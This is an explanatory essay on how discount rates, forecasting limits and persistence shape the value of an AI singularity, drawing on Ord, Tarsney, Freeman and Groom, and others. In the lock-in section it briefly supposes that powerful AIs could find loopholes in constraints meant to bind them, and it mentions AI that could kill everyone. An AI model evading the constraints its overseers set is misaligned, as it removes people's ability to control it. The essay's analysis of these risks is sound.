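# Long time horizons, discounting and the value of an AI singularity

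## What are discounting, a long time horizon and a singularity?

Discounting means giving a benefit or a harm less weight the later it comes. Governments use it to compare the cost of a railway or a flood barrier, most of which they pay now, with benefits that arrive over decades. A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. Such a transition could bring very large and lasting gains, or it could end humanity, and either way most of the consequences would lie far in the future. How good or bad a singularity looks today therefore depends partly on how much weight the far future gets, so two people who agree on every fact about the technology can still disagree about its value.

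### The discount factor

A discount factor is the weight given today to a unit of benefit at a later date. If the factor for a given year is 0.6, then 100 units of benefit in that year count for 60 now. At a constant yearly rate r, the factor after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, from HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, discounts year by year instead, using (1/(1 + r))^t. The two formulas nearly agree for small rates. At 3.5% over 30 years, the first gives 0.350 and the second gives 0.356.

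Discounting compounds, with each year removing a fixed share of the remaining weight given to the future. A modest rate therefore has little effect over a working life but a large one over the life of a civilisation.

| Yearly rate | After 50 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.0000003 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |

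The lowest of these rates gives a benefit 50 years from now about four times as much weight as the highest does. For a benefit 500 years from now, it gives two million times as much. At a rate of 1%, the welfare of eight billion people living 5,000 years from now counts for less than two trillionths of one person's welfare today.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) that, at a discount rate of 1% a year, a stream of damage that begins in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts as less bad than a single year of the same damage now. The discount factor after 500 years is 0.0067, and the damage from then on adds up to 100 times that, or about two thirds of one present year, because nearly all of the billion years add almost nothing.

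Ord notes that most of what economists evaluate has a time horizon of a generation or less, over which the choice between a 0% and a 1% discount rate matters little. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend standard rates for the first 125 years and no standard rate after that. For longer projects, they want officials to set out the effects on welfare explicitly, because nobody can estimate the right rate without error and the error compounds with time. Arguments about a singularity concern horizons that start at roughly 125 years and run to thousands or millions of years.

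### Three reasons to discount

People discount for different reasons, and a single percentage can hide which one is at work.

Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less solely because it comes later. Suppose two people have equally good lives and are equally certain to exist, but one lives now and the other in 2300. A positive ρ means giving the later person's welfare less weight. Whether this is defensible is a long-standing dispute, and *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the arguments on both sides.

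Another reason is that later people will probably be richer. A hundred pounds means more to someone poor than to someone rich, so if incomes keep rising, an extra hundred pounds will do less good in a century than it does today. Time matters in this argument only as a proxy for economic growth, a distinction Tarsney draws in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change*. If the people of 2300 turn out poorer than we are, the same reasoning gives their hundred pounds more weight than ours.

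Finally, humanity may die out before a distant benefit arrives. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2007 review of climate policy, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and discounted welfare for no other reason. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000 years. The arithmetic is the same as for pure time preference, so the top row of the table fits both, but someone who discounts only for extinction still gives full weight to the welfare of anyone alive in the year 7000.

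This last reason supports discounting only for background risk, meaning risk that stays the same whatever we decide, as Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Extinction that our own choice might cause has to be counted in full, including all the welfare it would prevent. A society deciding whether to switch on a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone cannot account for that danger by raising its discount rate, because the danger itself would then make the loss look smaller.

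### The Ramsey rule

Economists combine pure time preference and growth in a formula that they trace to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

consumption discount rate = ρ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The result is the yearly rate at which extra consumption counts for less, not the rate at which welfare counts for less.

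Suppose that an extra pound adds c^(−η) to the welfare of a person who consumes c a year. With η = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gains half as much welfare from the pound. If consumption grows at rate g, then after t years it is e^(gt) times as large, and an extra pound adds e^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as it would today. Pure time preference multiplies this by e^(−ρt), so a pound received in t years has a weight of e^(−(ρ + ηg)t) relative to a pound today.

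For years the British Treasury took ρ to be 0.5%, η to be 1 and g to be 2%, so the rule gave 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%. Over 35 years, growth at 2% doubles consumption, which halves the good that an extra pound does and so gives it a weight of 0.50. Pure time preference lowers that weight to 0.42. The Treasury then added 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%, which lowers the weight to about 0.29.

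According to Freeman and Groom, that extra 1% in the old guidance combined the end of humanity, individual deaths and the obsolescence of projects, without a figure for any of them. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction, which at 1% a year would give humanity a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Freeman and Groom keep the 1%, but as an adjustment for the fact that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. They also lower g to 1.5%, raise η to 1.25, subtract something for the possibility of economic disasters, compare the result with bond yields and the views of experts, and end at 3%. The government has since adopted that headline rate, as the University of York (2026) reported in November. The change raises the present value of a £100 benefit in 30 years from £36 to £41.

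A policy discount rate like this combines ethics, growth forecasts and risk. Anyone who wants to use it for the far future has to separate these parts first, because they do not all apply to the same things.

### Extra money and existence

The growth term is the part people most often misapply. It concerns the value of an additional pound to someone who exists anyway and is already well off, and has no bearing on how much that person's life is worth.

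After a century of 2% growth, people would consume about seven times as much as we do now. With η = 1, an extra pound would do them a seventh as much good as it does us, partly because they would already have so much. It would be absurd to value their lives at a seventh of ours, because if wealth does people any good, their lives would be better. The discount applies to an extra pound, whereas extinction would take away their whole lives.

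The Treasury's treatment of health is based on the same idea. Under the old rules, officials discounted gains in health at 1.5% instead of 3.5%. The difference of 2 percentage points is the growth term, which officials left out because a year of good health does not lose value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom want to abolish the special rate for the sake of consistency. They would convert health into money and discount it at the usual rate. But they also suggest that the money value of health could rise by about 2% a year, in which case, they say, the results would barely change.

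So the growth term, ηg, drops out of the discount rate when the question is whether people will exist at all. That leaves only pure time preference and the background chance that humanity ends for some other reason. A 3% rate may be sensible for evaluating a bridge but of very little use in judging how bad extinction would be.

### Three things people call a singularity

The word "singularity" has several meanings, and they do not all bear on value in the same way.

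One sense of "singularity" is a point beyond which we cannot predict the future. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann and described technology as seeming to approach "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularised the term. He compared the creation of minds greater than ours to the centre of a black hole because he thought we cannot foresee what lies past either.

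In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described how an intelligence explosion could happen. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. The process becomes an explosion only if each improvement makes at least one more possible on average. If improvements get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, progress slows.

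A growth model has an economic singularity if output or consumption goes to infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth never does this. Even an economy that doubles every year has finite output in any given year. But if the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, and the model has no value for output after that. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the model can't describe one from that date on, though it may describe the years before fairly well.

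Something can be a singularity in one of these senses but not in another. An intelligence explosion might level off well before it causes runaway economic growth. Anyone who extrapolates smooth curves through the singularity, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does, claims a kind of foresight that Vinge said was impossible. Everyday use is looser than any of the three. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity was under way, but he also called it part of "one crazy exponential", and exponential growth is not a singularity in the economic sense.

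### To adopt or to forgo

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the most important one.

Suppose a society can adopt an AI that brings a singularity, which would either make life much better for good or kill everyone. The society can instead forgo the technology forever and carry on as before. The economist Charles Jones posed this choice in a paper called "The AI Dilemma", and Ord worked out a more general version. The *risk cutoff* is the largest one-time risk of extinction at which adopting the AI is still better than forgoing it. The cutoff is useful for comparing theories of value because it reduces each one to a single number. If one person's cutoff is 2% and another's is 60%, they disagree about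 something important, and we can look for the assumption that explains the difference.

In the simplest case, the value of the future, V, is the number of people alive at each future moment multiplied by their average welfare and by the discount factor for that moment, summed over all time. Welfare is zero when a person would be indifferent to having more time at that level, and extinction also counts as zero because nobody is left. If success multiplies welfare at every later moment by k, the future is then worth kV. If the society survives the transition with probability s, adopting has an expected value of s × kV, and forgoing has a value of V. The two are equal when s = 1/k, so the risk cutoff is 1 − 1/k. The cutoff is 50% if the singularity would make life twice as good and 90% if it would make life ten times as good. Ord finds the latter result "a little disconcerting".

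As long as V is finite, the cutoff is the same for someone who discounts welfare at 3% as for someone with no pure time preference, because discounting shrinks the society's possible gain and possible loss in the same proportion. The size of the future population and the background risk of extinction also cancel, provided that the choice changes neither.

This depends on the gains starting at once and scaling up everything that follows. Suppose the society takes the risk now but life only becomes twice as good 50 years later, with population and welfare otherwise constant. The cutoff is then 49% for someone who discounts welfare at 0.1%, 38% at 1% and 18% at 3%. If the wait is 500 years, the cutoff is still 38% at 0.1%, but it falls to 0.7% at 1% and almost zero at 3%. The discount rate therefore matters much more when a singularity's benefits come late than when they start immediately.

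A risk below the cutoff makes adopting better than *never* adopting, but that doesn't mean we should go ahead, because there may be other options. Ord gives the example of someone dying of thirst. A bottle of water may be worth a million dollars to them, but they would be foolish to pay that much next door to a shop that sells it for a dollar. He adds that most of the people who worry about extinction from AI want to develop it more slowly and carefully, not give it up. Choosing that option means weighing years of lost benefit against a lower chance of disaster, and the discount rate does not cancel out of that comparison.

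## Can anything be foreseen beyond a singularity?

The risk cutoff depends on k, the factor by which a successful singularity would improve life, so giving k a value means making a claim about life after the singularity. Vernor Vinge doubted that we can make such claims. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a February 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, he wrote that events after a singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He thought it followed "almost by definition" that long-term thinking is impractical if a singularity is coming.

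### Planning for a future without one

Vinge still regarded a singularity as the likeliest future short of catastrophe, yet he spent the talk on futures without one. If none came, he reasoned, planning beyond the next fifty years could matter a great deal. His scenarios all begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers never work out how to exploit faster hardware. Big automation projects fail one after another, demand for better chips dries up, and nobody builds a strong AI. He then described three ways in which history might continue:

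- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation. One "bad afternoon" they fight the war, and the survivors dwindle to extinction.
- In "The Golden Age", the population settles at around three billion, and education and peace bring a very long good time. People live long, youthful lives, so they have a personal stake in the coming centuries.
- In "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge thought the most probable, catastrophes and recoveries follow one another for thousands of years.

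He wanted cheap access to space and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, partly because humanity has only one planet's worth of experience to learn from.

It makes sense to plan for the case in which a plan can do some good, but the plan is worth less because that case may not occur. Suppose a singularity has a 2% chance of happening each year and would make a certain plan pointless. The plan then has a 36% chance of still mattering in fifty years and a 13% chance in a hundred, almost exactly the weights that a 2% discount rate would give it.

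Vinge did not follow his own rule, either. He wrote that space settlement would probably be important after a singularity too, and he told his audience that he expected AIs to keep humanity around as a backup. He evidently thought he had reasons for these forecasts.

We can also compare two policies towards AI without being able to describe the future they would lead to, as long as we have some reason to think that one is more likely than the other to turn out well. Similarly, a parent who saves money for a newborn can expect it to help without knowing what the child will want to buy in thirty years.

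Three years earlier, the foundation had heard a talk critical of the singularity by another science-fiction writer, Bruce Sterling. In his introduction, *Bruce Sterling* (2004), Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the foundation, observed that technology accelerates so fast that many people expect the world to become unrecognisable within a few years and conclude that long-term thinking "must be either impossible or irrelevant". In the talk, *The Singularity* (2004), Sterling called the singularity an "end-of-history notion" and mocked believers who see no need to persuade voters or raise funds because they expect the smooth trend on a graph to continue without their help. He wanted people to think of the future as a process in which something always follows whatever comes next. Even after a singularity, he said, people would find most things banal, and further singularities would arrive on different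 schedules.

Sterling may be right that the belief discourages those who hold it, but it could still be true. Brand's phrase is more useful here, because "impossible" and "irrelevant" are different objections. Long-term thinking is impossible if we cannot tell which actions would help, and irrelevant if nothing we do would last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney draws much the same distinction and thinks ignorance is the more serious obstacle. He imagines someone who knows the true chances of every consequence of every action. That person could write a book of precise instructions for the people who matter most, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to make them follow it. It is hard to believe that such a book could not improve the far future. Tarsney argues that if we cannot do the same, it is because we don't know what to write.

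### How well have long-range forecasts done?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct. Albright argued that forecasters in these fields could simply extend existing trends, because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was already falling.

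Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) set a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They examined forecasts that gave a year for some event, and counted a forecast as successful only if that year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. For example, a 1990 prediction that a technology would arrive in 2010 had a horizon of 20 years, so the technology had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. About 38% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years passed, but only 14% of the longer ones did. Of the nine attributes they compared, only the forecasting method and the length of the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. When forecasts were wrong, events came earlier than predicted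 about as often as they came later.

Kott and Perconti (2018) report a far more encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a policy report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. As in Albright's review, forecasts about information technology were more accurate. Of 38 forecasts about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare, 36 were at least half true, compared with 30 of 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles.

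Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from what counts as success. Kott and Perconti asked whether a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, so a technology that arrived ten years early still counted. They also left out forecasts too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible that" into "will". Their most important limitation, which they stress themselves, is that they counted only technologies the forecasters had listed, and not those that appeared without anyone predicting them. That omission is serious for a singularity, because the outcome may be decided by a development nobody has thought of.

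Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far its staff should trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that past forecasts could teach him very little. Many were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and hardly anyone had recorded what a simple guess would have scored on the same questions. Without that comparison, a high or low score may only reflect how easy or hard the questions were. Fye and colleagues did compare their results with random guessing and claimed that the long-range forecasts did worse, but Muehlhauser did not find their comparison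 convincing.

The best-designed evidence is about politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and educated generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes over the same periods. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. One of their measures can be read as how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Border changes were harder to predict, and the specialists had no advantage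 there.

Some people can forecast 25 years ahead on some questions. But Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they point out that Pakistan was obviously more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. They also acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule.

All these successes depended on a trend continuing or a situation hardly changing, and a singularity would break that continuity. The longest horizon in any of these studies is 33 years, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts over more than a century from which anyone could draw conclusions. The record therefore gives some support to forecasts of what computers will be able to do, but almost none to forecasts of what a society of superintelligent machines would be like in the year 3000.

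### Forecasts of AI itself

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have shifted a good deal, even though they don't require seeing past the transition. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked when machines would be able to do every task better than people. The combined answer gave even odds by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047, 13 years sooner. Changing the wording of the question made an even bigger difference. AI Impacts also asked in 2023 when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the date for even odds was 2116, although a machine that can do every task better than people could presumably do every job.

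Debate does not seem to settle such disagreements. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, argued for four months about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side moved the other much. The tournament also included some questions that can now be checked. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, earlier than either group's median.

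That suggests that good judgement about elections and wars carries over imperfectly to AI. It does not show that the specialists are right about extinction, which is a different question. A plan that works only if a singularity arrives in a particular decade depends on the forecast's timing, which is the part with the worst record.

### How long does a difference last?

The far future is hard to predict, but it is also enormous, so forecasting accuracy alone can't settle whether to act for its sake. The decision depends on whether our ability to influence the far future shrinks faster than its size grows, and Tarsney built a model to find out.

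He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on research to reduce the risk of human extinction, for instance from engineered diseases. At about $3,000 to save a life, and 30 years of healthy life for each life saved, the public health spending buys 10,000 years of healthy life. The research aims to put the world into a better state, with a civilisation in it, and keep it there when it would otherwise have been empty.

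For the research to do much good in the long run, the better state must be much better than the alternative, and the money must make it noticeably more likely. Both states must also last. If the world would soon have recovered from the worse state anyway, we have gained very little. Tarsney concentrates on whether the two states last, because that separates a project for the far future from an ordinary one.

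Tarsney starts counting from the year 3022 and first estimates how much the money changes the chance that civilisation exists then. He supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise that chance by one percentage point. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10¹⁶ hours over that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total. Multiplying by 1% gives an increase of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He thinks the true figure is probably much higher, but when the facts are uncertain he tries to choose numbers that count against longtermism.

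After 3022, events can undo the difference. Tarsney calls them "exogenous nullifying events", "exogenous" because they are equally likely however we spend the money. Some, such as a later war or plague, would destroy a civilisation that our research had saved. Others would fill an empty world, for example if another intelligent species evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

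The expected benefit of the research is the increase in the chance of survival multiplied by the total value at stake in all future years, with the value in year t discounted by a factor of e^(−rt).

### Steady state and expansion

Suppose first that humanity stays on Earth and keeps producing about six billion years of healthy life every year. An increase of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the chance of survival is then worth 0.00012 healthy years for each calendar year that the difference lasts. To match the 10,000 healthy years from the health programme, the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average. Nullifying events would therefore have to happen less than once in that time, a rate of 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since the evolution of another intelligent species might alone push the rate above this.

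Now suppose that civilisation spreads into space at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star it reaches supports 300 million people. After t years it has settled a sphere with a radius of t/10 light years. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the population does too. With the density of stars in the Milky Way, the population after t years is roughly 28t³. The sum of t³ × e^(−rt) over all future years is 6/r⁴, so the expected benefit is about

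2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 28 × 6/r⁴ healthy years.

This equals 10,000 when r is about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years, which is a much easier condition to meet. Because of the fourth power, halving r multiplies the benefit by 16, and dividing r by ten multiplies it by 10,000. Growth slows once civilisation has filled the Milky Way and has to cross emptier space.

The following table gives the value of the extinction research as a multiple of the value of the health programme, as Tarsney calculated it.

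| Rate of nullifying events | Average time until one happens | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity expands into space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million a year | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

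The exact break-even points are easy to over-interpret because they depend on uncertain assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and civilisation on Earth produced a hundred times as much value as it does now, the research would be the better option without any expansion into space as long as r stayed below 0.6% a year. Those assumptions are no more far-fetched than the original ones. The more robust conclusion is that the answer depends on how long differences last, and we have very little idea how long that is.

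A singularity, if one comes at all, will probably come before 3022, the year Tarsney's model starts. Any effect it might have on our efforts is therefore not modelled separately but included in the first number, the one-in-50-trillion change in the chance of reaching that year. The model shows how to value a difference that has survived a singularity, but not how to estimate the chance of it surviving.

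### When the rate itself is uncertain

Tarsney explains that when r is uncertain, the chance of a difference lasting should be averaged across the possible values of r, not calculated from a single best guess. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year. The chance that a difference lasts a thousand years is practically zero if r is 1%, and 37% if r is 0.1%. The correct figure is the average of these two chances, about 18%, which is 45 times the 0.4% calculated from the average rate of 0.55%.

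The lower rate matters more the further ahead we look. The equivalent constant rate is 0.45% over 100 years, 0.17% over 1,000 years and 0.11% over 5,000 years. It falls because a reform that is still in place after a thousand years was almost certainly one of the durable kind.

In Tarsney's example this reverses the conclusion. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that humanity will never expand into space, and thinks that even if it does, there is only a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events are as rare as one in a million years. The chance that humanity expands and these events are that rare is then one in a million. But in that case the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health programme, so this possibility alone makes it worth 47 times as much on average.

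Most people will be uncomfortable with that calculation, as Tarsney is. Nearly all the value comes from a scenario that the decision-maker considers almost impossible, and whether such scenarios should guide us is disputed. The calculation shows only that we can't dismiss the far future on grounds of expected value by saying that the effects of our actions probably fade within a few centuries. The sceptic has to be extremely confident that they fade, or reject multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

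### A discount rate that is not a preference

The factor e^(−rt) has the same form as a discount factor and works the same way in a calculation, but it represents the probability that what we do now will still make a difference at time t. Someone with no pure time preference, who cares as much about a person in the year 7000 as about a neighbour, should still multiply by it, because by then something else will probably have determined how that person lives.

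A rate of pure time preference applies to all welfare in a given year, whereas r is specific to a particular action. Tarsney points out that a non-corroding object buried deep underground will very likely still be there in a million years. Burying it makes a very persistent but unimportant difference. A new law might make an important difference and last for thirty years. Using the same rate for both actions would be wrong for at least one of them.

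People can also change r. A constitution that is hard to amend lowers the rate at which later politicians undo a reform, and the traditions that have kept some religions going for so long may lower r too. Better knowledge would also lower it, because if we learned which institutions tend to last, we could focus on those. A rate of pure time preference measures how much we care about the future, so nothing we build or discover can lower it.

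The two rates can be added together if someone accepts both. In the expansion case, a pure time preference of 0.014% a year would be enough to make the health programme the better choice, even if nothing could ever undo the effect of the research. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year reflects only the chance of extinction. On Tarsney's cautious numbers, if that chance stayed the same after 3022, the health programme would be about 3,000 times as good as the research, even for someone who cares about later people as much as present ones.

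Like the background risk of extinction, r leaves out any danger that our own choice creates.

### Could a singularity make the future more predictable?

A singularity might make the effects of earlier actions last, although so far it has looked like the greatest nullifying event, one that would wipe out most of those effects. Lock-in is a state of the world, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, that persists for a very long time. If a singularity led to lock-in, whatever shaped the world just before it could go on shaping it for millions of years, and differences that now fade would persist.

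Values and institutions change today because rulers die and their successors want other things, officials reinterpret their instructions, and rival states conquer or outcompete one another. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, could remove these causes. Software doesn't age, and people can copy it exactly and check the copies for errors. An institution run by such software could therefore keep a detailed record of its founders' aims, consult the same AI about how to interpret them, and pursue them for millions of years or longer. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, similarly argued that some decisions this century could have effects that never fade, such as who controls the most advanced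 AI, what values people give it and who may claim resources in space.

If they are right, r might start high and then fall to almost nothing. Suppose that every arrangement has a 20% chance of collapsing in each of the ten years after a singularity, and that whatever survives the decade is secure. An arrangement then has an 11% chance of lasting, so its expected effect falls by 89% and then stops falling. With a constant rate, the losses would go on compounding. A single loss of 89% matters little when a great deal is at stake over a very long time.

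On Tarsney's original numbers, such an arrangement would need less than a 1.3% chance of failure per century to do better than break even if humanity expands into space, and less than one in 800,000 if it stays on Earth. An institution with an even chance of lasting 2,000 years, which would be remarkable by historical standards, has about a 3.4% chance of failure per century, which is too high in either case. These figures are for research on extinction, and an attempt to improve the world's values would have its own. But they show that lock-in must be far more reliable than any human institution has been, and the argument that AI could achieve this is based on how computers work rather than on any example.

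It is also only an argument that lock-in is feasible, which doesn't mean it will happen. Somebody would have to want it, gain enough control to impose it, and keep that control during the fastest change in history, while the machines they relied on became cleverer than they were. AIs that could enforce a constitution for a million years might also be able to find its loopholes. The claim that somebody will manage all this is a long-range technological forecast, and the record of such forecasts gives us no reason to be confident either way.

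Lock-in also does not tell us which actions would make the future better, and an action is worth taking for the sake of a locked-in future only if we can tell whether it is more likely to help or harm. Suppose a campaign has a 51% chance of making a good lock-in more likely and a 49% chance of making it less likely by the same amount. Its expected value is 2% of what it would be if we were certain that it helped, which is plenty when the stakes are large enough. But if the chances are exactly equal, the expected value is zero, however long the effects last. Even a little knowledge of an action's likely effect is therefore extremely valuable when the outcome will be locked in.

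Tarsney sets out a similar objection on behalf of the sceptics whose view he tests. Some features of society may have several stable states, and anyone who could identify these features could influence them while they were still malleable, but the sceptics argue that we understand societies too poorly to do so. Tarsney himself suggests that reducing the risk of extinction may be the better investment, because changes to institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, or easier to achieve later if we fail now. A reliable lock-in would weaken this argument, because it would make bad values almost as hard to reverse as extinction.

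Nothing has to keep extinction in place, because nobody would be left to reverse it. Tarsney thinks we can safely assume that a replacement civilisation would appear no more often than once in a million years. We also know that extinction would be bad, at least if we expect the future to be good on the whole. This makes it much easier to foresee the loss of human life from a failed singularity than to foresee what living in a successful one would be like. So k is the number we know least about in the choice between adopting and forgoing.

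## Should a later person's welfare count for less?

Even if we knew exactly how people will live in the year 3000, we would still have to decide how much their welfare matters now. Pure time preference, ρ, gives their welfare less weight only because they live later, after we have allowed for growth and for the chance that nobody will be alive. Ord notes that philosophers almost uniformly think ρ should be zero. Economists usually choose a positive rate, such as 1% a year, and some defend it on moral grounds.

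### The case for zero

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". His only qualification was that our effects on later people are less certain. Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 paper on saving, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Some critics of utilitarianism also reject such discounting. John Rawls saw no grounds for pure time preference, and the philosopher Simon Caney argues that when people live does not affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are.

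Derek Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would have the next day, and it seems no excuse that the child had not been born when the glass was left. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen ask us to imagine learning at twenty-one that we will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At ρ = 1%, fifty years of life lost after 2,000 years count for about as much as three seconds lost today, so even a little enjoyment of the dessert would outweigh our early death. Parfit thought that people who discount for time usually have in mind something that roughly correlates with it, such as uncertainty or rising wealth, and should discount for that instead.

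Some public rules already come close to a zero rate. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) gives the example of nuclear waste, where regulators want a very low chance of a leak over ten thousand years. Even a modest discount rate would make deaths after the first few centuries almost irrelevant. Arrow thought it reasonable that all generations should count alike, but he concluded that ρ must be positive because the present generation would otherwise have to give up too much.

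### How much would we have to save?

Arrow's calculation uses a model from Ramsey's paper. Each pound of capital produces α pounds a year, however much capital there already is. If people save a share s of their income, then capital, income and consumption all grow at the rate sα. At the best saving rate, the return on capital equals the consumption discount rate from the Ramsey rule:

α = ρ + η × sα

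When ρ is zero, α cancels and s = 1/η. Arrow cites estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which implies that people should save at least two thirds of their income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and suggests, very tentatively, a ρ of about 1%.

But a pure time preference rate of 1% still leaves the best saving rate high. Solving the equation for s gives (α − ρ)/(ηα). With a 5% return on capital and η = 1.5, raising ρ from zero to 1% lowers the best saving rate from 67% to 53%. Lowering it to 25% would require a ρ of about 3.1%, or an η of 4 with no pure time preference.

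The two-thirds figure also depends on extra capital always being as productive as the capital before it. In practice, a second lathe is of little use to someone who can only work one. In the standard growth model, returns to capital diminish and long-run growth comes from better technology, so there is less to gain from saving. If capital earns a third of all income and wears out at 5% a year, and technology raises incomes by 2% a year, the best saving rate with η = 1.5 and ρ = 0 is 29%, roughly what the world already saves. Arrow's model is therefore a poor guide to saving today, but it could be a better one after a singularity if machines can do all human work, since capital would then no longer need people to operate it.

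Parfit instead replied that if we think the sacrifice excessive, our real belief is that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, and we can state that limit directly. A discount rate also limits what we must give up to benefit later people, but it makes harm to them count for almost nothing. Someone who accepts a limit on sacrifice can still think it wrong to harm later people, for example by leaving broken glass in a wood.

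### Futures without an end

A more abstract argument concerns a world that lasts forever. In Arrow's simple version, people live on a constant income and cannot save, except that the first generation can give up some of its income. Each unit it gives up provides every later generation with a small extra amount. However small that amount is, the gains add up to infinity, so whatever the first generation has given up, it ought to give up more, short of its entire income.

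In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved more generally that a ranking of endless futures must favour earlier generations if it meets two conditions: a tiny change in a future never makes it jump in the ranking, and a future always moves up if one generation gains and none loses. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved a related result, that no complete ranking can meet both conditions and also leave a future's rank unchanged whenever two generations swap places.

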